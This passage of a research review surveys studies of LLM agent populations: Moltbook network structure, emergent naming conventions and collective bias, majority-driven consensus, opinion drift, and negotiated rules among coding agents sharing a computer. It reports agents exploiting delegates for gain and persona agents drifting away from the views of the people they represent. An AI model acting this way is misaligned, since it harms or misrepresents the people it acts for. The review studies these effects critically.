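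These complaints may not amount to enforcement, because they don't penalize the spammer. Agents could penalize posts with downvotes but rarely did. *Form Without Function* counted 19,340 downvotes on posts against 3.16 million upvotes, whereas on Reddit 10–20% of votes are typically downvotes. Feng and colleagues also did not show that the complaints reduced the spam. On 14 February, Moltbook itself added a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in "general" to its instructions, and the daily number of such posts there fell by 83%. But other posting declined at the same time, so the share of cryptocurrency posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

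Feng and colleagues also describe conflict as contagious. About 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The hostile posts might have prompted the hostile comments, or the subject may have provoked both. Comparing hostile and friendly posts on the same subject would help separate these explanations.

### Replies that nobody answers

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examines Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents were active. The overall structure of their network resembled that of human networks. Activity was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.839 on a scale from 0 (all agents are equally active) to 1 (a single agent does everything). On average, about three reply links separated any two agents, slightly fewer than on Facebook in the early 2010s. Holtz warns that such a "small world" is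 not evidence of social life, because a few long-range links shorten the paths in almost any network.

The resemblance did not extend to individual conversations. No one replied to 93.5% of the comments, and 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of other messages. The average comment was 1.07 levels below the post, where 1 means a direct reply to it. Reddit threads commonly reach ten levels or more once a conversation develops. *Form Without Function* found similar results over 40 days and 6.7 million comments, and also examined whether authors return to their own threads.

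| Measure | Agents on Moltbook | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that run in both directions, first 3.5 days | 19.7% | 30–70% on some social networks | Holtz |
| Links that run in both directions, first 40 days | 3.3% | 22% on Twitter, 30–60% on Reddit | *Form Without Function* |
| Threads in which the author comments | 8.6% | 30–40% on Reddit | *Form Without Function* |

The human figures for links should be compared with the Moltbook figures with care, because they measure different things. The Twitter figure counts people who follow each other, and a follow takes one click and then lasts, whereas the Moltbook figures count agents that have commented on each other's contributions. The drop from 19.7% to 3.3% is probably due partly to growth, since each agent had many more agents to comment on and most soon became inactive.

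*Form Without Function* also reports that 85.6% of threads were flat, meaning that no comment received a reply. This figure overstates the lack of conversation, because a thread with a single comment is always flat. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of threads with at least 25 comments were flat, though the longest chain in these threads was typically just three comments.

*Form Without Function* also used a program trained on human debates to classify whether comments engaged with what they replied to. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and open disagreement in only 0.01%. The study did not run the same program on a human forum, so it is hard to say how unusual the 64.6% is. The program would also count a friendly "welcome" under an introduction as unconnected.

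*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) makes the fairest comparison between Moltbook and a human platform. It applies the same methods to Moltbook's first six months and to six months of Reddit from January 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create communities. In groups of three users, Reddit had more mutual exchanges and more chains in which one person comments on a second, who comments on a third. The only pattern that stood out on Moltbook was an agent commenting on two others and getting no reply from either.

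Di Ciocco and colleagues also asked whether communities with the same commenters discuss related subjects, as they would if commenters followed their interests. On a scale where 1 means the same content, groups of Reddit communities that shared commenters scored 0.61, against 0.34 when the researchers shuffled the contents. On Moltbook, the scores were 0.43 and 0.35. By this measure, the link between shared commenters and related subjects is less than a third as strong among agents. The cause is uncertain, because eighteen years separate the two forums and the settings chosen by the agents' owners are hidden. But the difference itself is measured against a shuffled baseline, not inferred from a resemblance between curves.

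### Is the network fragile?

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, mapped who commented on whom among 39,924 agents. Nearly all of them belonged to one connected group. The researchers then deleted agents and measured how much of this group stayed connected.

| Agents deleted | At random | Most commented on | Most active in commenting on others |
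|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Deleting a random fifth of the agents left nearly all the others connected, but deleting the fifth that had commented on the most other agents left only 15% of the group connected. A densely linked core of 343 agents, 0.9% of the total, kept much of the network connected.

Human networks with a few very well-connected members also withstand random losses but are vulnerable to targeted ones. Sodano and colleagues point out this similarity but did not repeat the deletions on a human network, so their figures cannot show that Moltbook is more fragile than Reddit. There is also some doubt about who Moltbook's best-connected members are. One account, most likely a script, wrote 120,969 of the 1.54 million comments, nearly 8%. If Moltbook deleted it, many agents would lose their only link on the map,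 but they could all still read the same feed, so the map's fragility is weak evidence that news would stop spreading.

The evidence that the network is lopsided does seem solid. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared the network with randomised versions and found differences that unequal activity alone could not explain. The best-connected agents dealt mostly with poorly connected ones, and the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Holtz found the same hub-and-spoke pattern in Moltbook's first days.

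### How much is due to the forum's instructions?

If agents rarely answer each other, it may be because they were never instructed to. Agents on Moltbook follow a checklist that the forum itself provides. *Form Without Function* identifies six changes across 41 archived copies of the forum's instruction files and compares agents' behaviour before and after each change.

On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, it rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post merely because some time had passed. Posts per day fell from 33,868 to 17,616. These comparisons have no control group, Moltbook made some of the changes together, and activity was already declining. A cap on actions would also reduce them in any population. Even so, the shifts were so sudden that it is hard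 to attribute the volume of posts to the agents' interactions alone.

The old checklist didn't tell agents to check for replies to their own posts or to upvote, although a separate reference file recommended upvoting. This probably explains some of why agents rarely joined the threads they had started and rarely voted. The new checklist made responding to activity on their own posts the first priority. Over the next four days, the share of threads in which the author took part barely changed, going from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may be too short to show an effect, but about two thirds of the posts in De Marzo and colleagues' data date from after the checklist changed, and long chains of replies were still rare.

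The upvote gap also remained once the old checklist was no longer in use. Agents were now explicitly told to upvote what they enjoyed, yet the exponent stayed well below 1. A missing instruction would have been a poor explanation anyway, because a general shortage of upvotes lowers every average without changing the exponent. Of the differences between agents and people in these studies, this one has held up against the most alternative explanations.

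The test for socialization, by contrast, dates from February, before the rewrite. It found that agents ignore feedback, but those agents' checklist didn't include looking for any. Repeating the test on posts from the summer would show whether agents that read their replies also learn from them.

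## How do agents agree on a convention without being told to?

Researchers studying Moltbook cannot easily tell whether agents picked up a behavior from each other or were told to do it by their owners or the forum. In a controlled experiment, researchers write all the instructions and can offer agents a choice between equally good options. If the agents still end up making the same choice, they have formed a convention. A convention doesn't need the kind of enforcement that some agents on Moltbook attempted against spam.

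### The naming game, step by step

The best-known experiment of this kind is the naming game, which researchers had already tried with people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play it, all running on the same model. At each step, a program draws two agents at random and shows each one ten letters in a freshly shuffled order. Both agents pick a letter at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ.

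Each agent reads a prompt about a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and answers which letter Player 1 should choose. The prompt doesn't mention a population, or that the partner changes every time. The agent sees only the two letters and the points from each of its last five encounters. The agents therefore have a reason to match their current partner, but no instruction for all 24 to agree.

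In the first encounters the agents' memories are empty, so they guess. If their guesses are spread evenly over the ten letters, a pair matches one time in ten. If one agent plays K and its partner plays T, both lose 50 points. Next time, each will probably try the letter it saw the other play. After a match, each will almost certainly repeat its letter. In a version with only two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated a successful first choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a failed one 97.3% of the time.

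These two habits alone would not create a convention. If both agents switch after a mismatch, they swap letters, and K and T have as many followers as before. Agreement depends on the exceptions, in which an agent that has already succeeded with K meets a T but keeps K. If its partner then switches to K, K gains a follower, and K players will match slightly more often from then on.

For a while several letters are about equally popular, and then one quickly takes over. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group shared a letter by about round 15. Rounds are longer in larger groups, so each agent plays about the same number of times per round whatever the group's size. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

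### A bias that first choices don't reveal

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, though interchangeable letters should win about equally often. When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations settled on A because single agents already preferred it. But when the list had ten letters and no A, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents still favoured particular letters, even though single agents showed no significant preference in their first choices. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

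The researchers traced the bias to its origin in the version with two letters, Q and M. Agents on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second, both within the range of chance. In the third, when they had past encounters to draw on, they picked it 56.3% of the time. Agents that had matched on M and then met a Q stuck with M 16% of the time, while agents with the opposite history stuck with Q only 6% of the time. M therefore lost fewer followers, became more common and produced more matches. The bias also appeared with other wordings of the prompt, with random strings in place of letters, and in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions.

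Whether this bias is emergent depends on how thoroughly we test a single agent. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated that an agent with two options and a memory of up to five encounters can have 1,365 different memories. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used that table to simulate whole populations without calling the model again. The simulations closely matched populations of real agents. So the bias was already present in how one model reacts to its history, but finding it takes the full table and a simulation. Most people would check for bias by testing the model's first choice, which misses it.

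The follow-up replaced letters with eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, and compared four models. Interaction could amplify, create or reverse a preference. For instance, single agents on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. The four models' first choices between "her" and "his" were nearly the same, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

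Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. One early coincidence can decide the outcome in a group of three, but coincidences cancel out among 1,000 agents, so even a slight bias wins almost every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large Llama populations often failed to settle at all on two pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more". A company that tests a group of ten agents might therefore see mixed results, then get the same result almost every time with a thousand.

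### How few agents can overturn a convention?

Once a population has settled on a convention, it usually keeps it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable a convention is by starting with a population whose memories contained only successes with one of two letters. They then added a committed minority of agents that always play the other letter. For people, estimates of the share needed to overturn a convention range from 10% to 40% in theoretical models, and a laboratory experiment found a threshold of about 25%.

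Among the agents, the share that had to be committed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%. A single committed agent in a population of 48 on Llama 3 could overturn the weaker letter, the one the collective bias works against. On Llama 2, overturning the stronger letter took about 16 of 24 agents, which is a majority. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A minority that pushes in the direction the model already leans needs very few members. The extremes are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and a persistent dissenter can fill a shorter memory sooner. But the range is so wide that a general rule such as "a quarter is enough" looks unsafe for agents.

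### The pull of the majority

The naming game rewards agents for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed that incentive in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. Their agents start evenly split between two meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z". At each turn, one agent receives a list of all the others, under random names, with the label each currently supports. It then chooses which label to support, with no memory of earlier turns. The program keeps swapping the two labels at random to cancel any preference for one letter.

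The researchers summarise the state of a group of $N$ agents as

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of agents on each side. An even split gives $m = 0$ and full agreement gives 1 or −1. They then measured how often an agent chose the first option at each value of $m$. For nine of the ten models (GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception), the answers fitted the same S-shaped curve:

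$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. Only β, which the researchers call the majority force, differs between models. At β = 0, an agent ignores the list and chooses at random. At a very high β, it always joins the majority, however slim.

From this curve we can work out where a group will end up. If agents choose the first option with probability $P(m)$, the average of their new choices is $P(m) - [1 - P(m)]$, which is just tanh(β*m*). The group stops moving when this new average equals the old one:

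$$m = \tanh(\beta m)$$

Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent responds to the average of all the others instead of to particular neighbours. This assumption is often a crude simplification, but here every agent does see the whole group. The same equation describes a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the way most of the others do.

An even split, $m = 0$, always solves the equation, but it lasts only if small majorities shrink. When *m* is near zero, tanh(β*m*) is close to β*m*, so the majority among new choices is about β times the present one. Any chance majority fades if β is below 1, and a small one grows if β is above 1.

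| Share now choosing the first option | Chance that the next agent chooses it, β = 0.8 | Chance that the next agent chooses it, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 56% |
| 70% | 65% | 72% |
| 83% | 74% | 83% |
| 95% | 81% | 90% |

With β = 0.8, an agent's chance of picking the majority choice is always lower than the share of agents who already hold it, so no majority lasts and the group drifts back to an even split. With β = 1.2, a lead of 55% to 45% grows until about 83% of the agents share one choice ($m$ ≈ 0.66). If 95% agreed, the majority would shrink to the same 83%.

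So a β above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily full agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. In a group of $N$ agents, we should expect about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, and this number falls below one only if β exceeds roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold with a longer derivation. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, a group can agree completely only by rare chance, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group.

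### How large a group can agree?

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, within ten updates per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B came close but did not reach full agreement in the time allowed.

Larger groups face a higher threshold, and for most models β also falls as the group grows. Each model therefore has a critical group size beyond which agreement becomes practically impossible. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment. In another test, 150 agents running Llama 3 70B split up whenever they failed to agree, until the fragments were small enough to be stable. One fragment of 25 agents agreed quickly.

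Models with higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning generally had larger critical sizes. The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may well agree in much larger groups if the trend has continued. However, the evidence for the largest groups is limited, because GPT-4 Turbo's average time to agreement is based on only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

Counting ability does not explain why GPT-4 Turbo follows majorities and GPT-3.5 Turbo does not. De Marzo and colleagues asked the models which of two letters was more frequent in a sequence. With 501 letters and a nearly even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 75% and GPT-4o 76%. The researchers conclude that the social framing of the task matters. The usual prompt called the other agents "your friends", which may invite conformity, and two of five alternative wordings changed Llama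 3's curve considerably. The most capable models were less sensitive to the wording.

The paper compares these sizes with the 150 to 300 people who can supposedly maintain an informal group. This comparison is weak because people keep up relationships with one another, while the agents only read a list. When *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, De Marzo said that "a basic ingredient is in place", but that the results do not show agents working together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*).

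A larger group seems to make agreement harder when every agent sees the whole list, but in the naming game it mostly makes the outcome more certain. The likely reason is how much each agent has to read. In the naming game, an agent remembers five encounters whether the population has 24 members or 1,000, while in the other experiment the list grows with the group. On a large forum, agents might therefore agree more easily through many small exchanges than by looking at a tally of everyone's opinion, though nobody in these studies compared the two directly.

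### When one answer may be better than another

Most disagreements involve reasons as well as labels. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents, on two kinds of question. One kind was competition mathematics problems with two possible answers, for which each agent's expertise was the worked solution to a different problem. The other was political statements, such as that billionaires should not exist in a just society, on which each agent spoke for a person with a given background and outlook. They chose questions on which the agents' first answers varied.

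A fixed network links each agent to some of the others, and the agent's prompt describes each of these neighbours as one it tends to agree or disagree with. In every round, the agent reads its neighbours' latest messages, votes five times, and sends a two-sentence message with its current answer and main reason. The run ends after eight rounds.

The five votes show how firmly an agent holds its opinion. An agent's score is the average of its votes, with yes counted as +1 and no as −1, so an agent that always votes yes scores 1 and one that votes yes three times scores 0.2. A community's net opinion is the average of these scores, and its conviction is the average of their squares. Communities with a net opinion of zero can differ in conviction. If every agent splits its votes three to two, with half the agents leaning yes and half leaning no, conviction is 0.04, which El and colleagues call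 indifference. If half the agents are sure of yes and half are sure of no, conviction is 1 and the community is polarised. A community has reached consensus when nearly all its agents are sure of the same answer.

Conviction rose with all four models on both kinds of question, and consensus became steadily more common. The names of the three regimes can be misleading, because El and colleagues set the boundaries separately for each model to make the three groups about equal in size. With GPT-4o-mini on political statements, a community counts as indifferent if its conviction is below 0.96, even though more than 90% of its agents could have voted the same way five times out of five. The boundaries affect the percentage of communities in each regime but not the rise in conviction.

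#### Can a simple rule predict the votes?

El and colleagues fitted a rule with the same S-shaped curve as the majority force, but with a network in place of the average. In simplified form, the probability that agent $i$ votes yes in the next round is

$$P(s_i = +1) = \sigma\Big(a \sum_{\text{friendly } j} s_j + b \sum_{\text{unfriendly } j} s_j + g_i\Big)$$

Here $s_j$ is neighbour $j$'s current answer (+1 or −1), $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the two kinds of neighbour influence the agent, and $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimate from its persona and the question. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

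The researchers compared the rule with three simpler ones. Most agents keep their answer from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts no change would score well on ordinary accuracy. They therefore gave equal weight to agents that switched and agents that stayed, and to the two answers. On this scale, predicting no change in the next round scores 50. The table shows the range of scores across the four models, for questions and networks not used in the fitting.

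| Rule | Next round, political | Next round, maths | Whole run, political | Whole run, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 50 | 59–65 | 53–62 |
| Own leaning only | 46–60 | 45–59 | 46–60 | 45–59 |
| Own leaning plus the community's average | 54–68 | 65–73 | 57–66 | 56–68 |
| Own leaning plus friendly and unfriendly neighbours | 75–86 | 76–85 | 67–77 | 61–68 |

Knowing the network helps a lot in predicting the next round. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule also carried over to networks of quite different shapes, where it scored 85 to 98. Predicting a whole run from the first answers is harder. On mathematics, the full rule beats the community's average by only 0.1 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama. Part of this difficulty is unavoidable, because runs with the same personas, network and question often ended differently.

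The fitted pulls help explain why consensus was more common than lasting division. Friendly neighbours pulled agents strongly towards them in every case. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, unfriendly neighbours also pulled agents towards them, though more weakly, instead of pushing them away as expected. This mutual attraction makes it hard for two camps to stay apart.

#### Better answers in maths, drift in politics

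For all four models, discussing mathematics moved more communities from a wrong majority to a right one than from right to wrong. In the fitted rule, friendly neighbours had more influence when their answer was correct, perhaps because correct answers are easier to justify.

But talk may not explain all of the improvement. The agents had to vote without working through the problem, whereas their messages gave reasons, so later votes could draw on some reasoning that the first votes lacked. A single agent that wrote notes to itself for eight rounds might also have improved, but El and colleagues do not report such a control. The communities also drifted for reasons unrelated to truth. Llama communities moved towards one of the two answer labels whatever it stood for, and the share favouring the other label fell from 39% to 16%.

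Political statements have no correct answer, so the researchers tracked whether majorities moved left or right. The share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama stayed near 53%. GPT-4o-mini's communities began well to the left and still moved right, so a model's starting position did not predict the direction of the drift. The researchers used twelve statements, six for each side, and others might have produced a different drift.

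Such drift in any direction is a problem for agents that act for people. The personas did not change during the eight rounds. If an agent speaks for someone who supports stricter gun laws but votes against them after reading its neighbours' messages, it no longer represents that person, who never took part in the discussion.

### Do the agents agree because they are copies?

In nearly all of these groups, every agent ran on the same model, so the agents may have agreed simply because they shared a model.

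The naming game experiments show that agents running the same model still have to influence one another to agree on a convention. Identical agents start by choosing different letters, and repeated runs can end on different letters, so the shared model does not fix the answer in advance. Sharing a model does not guarantee agreement either, since 50 copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached it. Some models respond to other agents' influence much more than others do.

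It still matters that the agents are copies, partly because copies tend to make the same mistakes. In a naming game, they also react to the same history with the same slight bias, which adds up across the population. If half the agents had the opposite bias, the two biases might cancel out, or the population might take much longer to settle on a convention.

El and colleagues ran one experiment with a mixed group, in which 32 agents ran on GPT-5.6-sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each of the 32 personas appeared once on each model, so the two halves differed only in the model. The network rule, fitted to the whole group, predicted the next round about as well as before, scoring 82 on political statements and 80 on mathematics. It worked for both halves, which suggests that agents on different models influence one another in much the same way as agents on the same model. Over whole runs on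 mathematics, however, the community's average predicted better than the network rule, scoring 71 against 67.

This run used one network, with one attempt per question, and tested how well a rule predicts votes. El and colleagues do not report whether the mixed group reached consensus as often or as quickly as a group of 64 copies would have. Flint and colleagues also leave mixed populations for future work. They found that Qwen populations settle on "her" and Llama populations on "his", so researchers could test a mixed population by putting twelve agents of each kind into one naming game. If the group settles about as fast as a group of copies, agents do not need to share a model to form a convention. If each half keeps its own word, the copies objection is largely right, and researchers could infer little from the speeds and group sizes measured so far about an open forum whose members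 run on many different models.

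## Do agents create new institutions or repeat human ones?

An institution, unlike a shared letter or word, has rules that its members would sometimes gain by breaking. Agents have drawn up ration lists, traded votes and cited precedents against one another. It is hard to tell whether they invented any of these practices, because researchers write the agents' instructions and the models learned from many texts about how people govern themselves.

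### A test of novelty

Suppose several agents share a printer, and after a few days the agent that printed last always goes to the back of the queue. We should ask four questions before we call this a new institution.

1. Was the rule absent from the agents' prompt and environment?
2. Does it persist, and do the agents enforce it?
3. Does the outcome for the group change if we remove it?
4. Does it differ from the forms that people already use?

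A rule that agents devise themselves may not be new. Agents that share a printer, for example, may come up with a rule that is ordinary turn-taking, familiar from their training data. They may also cite the rule in every message without it changing the order in which they print. Only a comparison with a similar group that lacks the rule can show whether it has an effect. No one can be certain that people have never used a particular kind of institution, because there is no complete list of human institutions.

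### Bargaining for time on a computer

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (October 2026) describe an experiment in which five coding agents share one computer. Each agent has to rebuild a program from its executable and manual, usually within 25 minutes. It can't see the source code, so it must run the program to learn what it does. It can run commands only during time slots of at most five minutes each.

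An agent that wants a slot states its preferred place in the queue, how long it wants the slot for, and how many of its 1,000 credits it bids. It gives its reasons and may write private messages to the others. Every candidate then ranks all the candidates on a ballot, and a scheduler turns the ballots into a queue. Each agent in the queue pays its own bid when its slot begins. Time spent waiting in the queue counts toward the deadline, but time spent negotiating doesn't. When time runs out, each agent receives a report on what happened and starts on another program, for up to four programs in a row.

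The prompt tells agents to rank one another mainly by price but gives no rule for breaking ties. In one round, an agent running on GLM-5.3 bid 500 credits, three others bid 250 and the last bid 220. The lowest bidder, which would come fifth under every proposed schedule, offered one of the tied agents its vote for second place and asked for support in a later round. Meanwhile, two of the tied agents made their own deal, in which one took second place and promised to back the other next time.

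Kumar and colleagues count a behaviour as institutional if the agents find the rule themselves instead of receiving it from the environment (self-discovery) and the rule is meant to apply beyond the current round (persistence). Ten of their 21 categories of behaviour qualify. Language models acting as judges then estimated the percentage of rounds in which each behaviour appeared.

| Behaviour | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Four older or smaller models |
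|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity (a favour now for one later) | 19 | 13 | 18 | 21 | 0–4 |
| Forming a standing alliance | 14 | 10 | 27 | 16 | 0 |
| Protecting a reputation | 30 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Making or citing a rule | 19 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0–2 |
| Trading information for a place | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excluding others through an alliance | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortest job first (not institutional) | 44 | 32 | 26 | 50 | 14–41 |

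Political scientists use "logrolling" to mean vote trading, but Kumar and colleagues use it for trades of information, which only Opus 5 made. The exchange of ballots in the example falls under reciprocity in their scheme. Their line between institutional and ordinary behaviour is also a little arbitrary. They count putting the shortest job first as ordinary, yet one group of Kimi K3 agents made it part of a lasting rule.

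That group broke ties by price, then by the shorter slot, then by the tighter deadline. In round 19, worker 2 had won a tie against worker 5 because its slot was shorter. In round 31 the two tied again at 1,000 credits, but now worker 5 wanted 120 seconds and worker 2 wanted 150. Worker 2 asked for an exception. It had only about 152 seconds left, so if it went second it would get a useless 32 seconds, whereas worker 5 could go second and still have 75. Worker 5 replied that it had accepted the rule when it lost by it. Two other agents, which had run out of time and had nothing to gain, also sided with worker 5 because of the rule. (The prompt had told all of them to keep their remaining time private.)

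#### How new are these rules?

The agents seem to have come up with the favours and tie-breaks themselves, but not the auction, the ballots or the private messages. The prompts alone cannot explain the behaviour, because all eight models faced the same kind of environment and four of them hardly ever did anything institutional. When Kumar and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, it used a wider range of arguments but still formed no alliances and did no favours.

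However, the environment helped the rules last. A separate language model summarizes earlier rounds for each agent, and it is instructed to keep promises about future rounds almost word for word and to keep any rule for settling ties. The paper's appendix omits the prompts for private messages, so readers can't check whether those prompts also encourage deals.

This also affects the main evidence on persistence. With memory, GLM-5.3 agents showed reciprocity in 18% of rounds and formed alliances in 27%. Without memory, both figures fell to zero. Kumar and colleagues conclude, surely correctly, that such relationships need memory. But the prompt also tells agents with no record of earlier rounds not to act as if anyone had spoken before, so the zeros may partly reflect agents following that instruction.

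Enforcement was weak. The two bystanders voted to uphold the Kimi group's rule, but Kumar and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents punish those who break a deal. Alliances also tended to give way to bidding wars. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 300 to 875 credits for Kimi K3 and from 350 to 625 for GLM-5.3. The reports after each program may have hastened this, because they included instructions to abandon any strategy that had not led to a finished program. No agent finished its first program, so those instructions initially applied to every strategy.

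In individual rounds, the agents' rules can change who gets the machine. In one round, a GLM-5.2 agent with the highest bid gave up first place to an agent that needed 175 seconds and had less than a second to spare. Kumar and colleagues say they have not established whether the rules help or harm the group. They could find out by running the same agents on the same programs under a central scheduler and comparing how much working time each arrangement wastes.

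The forms are not new either. People have always exchanged favours and appealed to precedent, and computer scientists had described shortest-job-first scheduling by the 1960s. The method would also have made a new form hard to find. The researchers gave a language model the transcripts and the literature on economics and game theory, asked it to sort the behaviour, and then edited its categories by hand. This process would probably have put any behaviour without a human precedent under the nearest familiar name.

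### Joining a leader and leaving again

Agents in *SCARCE* could invent rules for breaking ties. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), from the same month, instead gave 30 agents a ready-made institution and let them decide how to use it. In its game, each agent can live alone or join a constituency, a group with a leader, called the centre, and other members, called delegates.

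Every constituency pays a fee of 1 point per round and splits it equally among its *m* members, so larger groups are cheaper. A delegate also pays 0.6 for giving up control. The centre can exploit any of its delegates, taking 0.4 from each of them in every round. The payoffs per round are

$$u_{\text{centre}} = -\frac{1}{m} + 0.4k, \qquad u_{\text{delegate}} = -\frac{1}{m} - 0.6 - 0.4z, \qquad u_{\text{alone}} = -1$$

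where *k* is the number of delegates the centre exploits, and *z* is 1 for an exploited delegate and 0 for any other. Membership is fixed for five rounds. After that, every exploited delegate has to leave, and the other agents may move, stay or volunteer to lead. After each round there is a 1% chance that the game ends.

An agent that joins a group as its fifth member gets −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8 per round if the centre treats it fairly and −1.2 if the centre exploits it. Alone, it would get −1, so joining is better if the centre exploits it in fewer than half of the rounds. In a group of two, even a fairly treated delegate gets −1.1, so a group needs at least three members to be worth joining.

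In this group of five, the centre gains about 1.96 points by exploiting one delegate for five rounds, allowing for the chance that the game ends early. The delegate then leaves, and the centre's share of the fee rises from 1/5 to 1/4. If nobody ever fills the empty place, the centre loses about 4.76 points over the rest of the game, so exploitation leaves it worse off. One departure matters less in a larger group. The later loss is about 2.26 points with seven members and 1.70 with eight, so the threat of leaving protects delegates only in groups of up to seven.

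This limit assumes that the place stays empty. If a newcomer fills it after five rounds, the loss in the group of five is only about 0.23 points, and the gain from exploitation easily exceeds it. In the simulations, centres could recruit new delegates, and agents that had left could often return.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with GPT-6 Luna, half starting with one centre over all 30 agents and half with every agent free. Each lasted 20 periods of five rounds. They call a period polycentric (having several centres of authority) if at least two groups have between three and seven members. Of the 200 periods, 117 were polycentric, including at least one in every simulation. But groups kept growing, exploiting their members, losing them and forming again. Some reached 14 members.

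The centres took 91.9% of the gains from sharing fees when agents started free, and 104.4% when they started under one centre. In the second case, the delegates together did slightly worse than if they had all lived alone.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions Luna had faced, without revealing Luna's choices. Both models volunteered to lead more than 96% of the time, but Sol began exploiting further delegates in 41.8% of the cases and Luna in 31.8%. In the cases where only Sol did so, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher fees after a departure, while Sol's emphasized that others would soon replace those who left. Sol's argument is the better one in a game where places refill, and it favors exploiting the delegates.

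The agents invented little here. The prompt supplied the centres, the fees and the right to leave, and the rules forced exploited delegates out. Agents could not send messages, so one that had suffered under a centre could not warn the others or propose a boycott. The appearance of several centres is weak evidence that the agents chose to have several. Nearly every free agent volunteered, and the rules created a new centre whenever at least one did, so agents that picked their groups at random might also have ended up with several. The study does not report this random baseline.

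In the game, delegation leaves the population as a whole better off, because every agent would otherwise pay the full fee. However, the delegates in the simulations that began under one centre would have been slightly better off without it.

### A language designed by six agents

Language is a natural place to look for something new, since agents could in principle agree on a way of writing that suits them better than English. On 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook opened, a post there presented version 0.1 of a language called Moltspeak. According to the post's title, six agents had designed the language while disagreeing about whether it should exist. *Autoreflection* (2026), a paper on how agents turn human culture into infrastructure for AI, lists the post among its sources.

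The post is evidence that a language was proposed, but it is unknown whether agents outside the six ever used it. An owner may also have asked for it. Li's keyword search for secret languages on Moltbook doesn't show whether agents used one, because agents can discuss such languages at length in plain English.

The evidence that agents had adopted Moltspeak would be posts that other agents wrote in it weeks later, and replies showing that they understood one another. Even then, the agents would be repeating a human practice, because people have been designing languages in committees since the nineteenth century. A language that only agents could use would be more novel.

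The phrasing of the *SCARCE* agents' private reasoning barely changed over four programs, even though they had good reason to develop shorthand because they negotiated the same kind of question repeatedly. The share of new words fell from about 50% to 12%, as it would for almost anyone who keeps writing about one subject. These figures don't cover the messages between agents, where a common language would matter most.

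### Fifty agents in Minecraft

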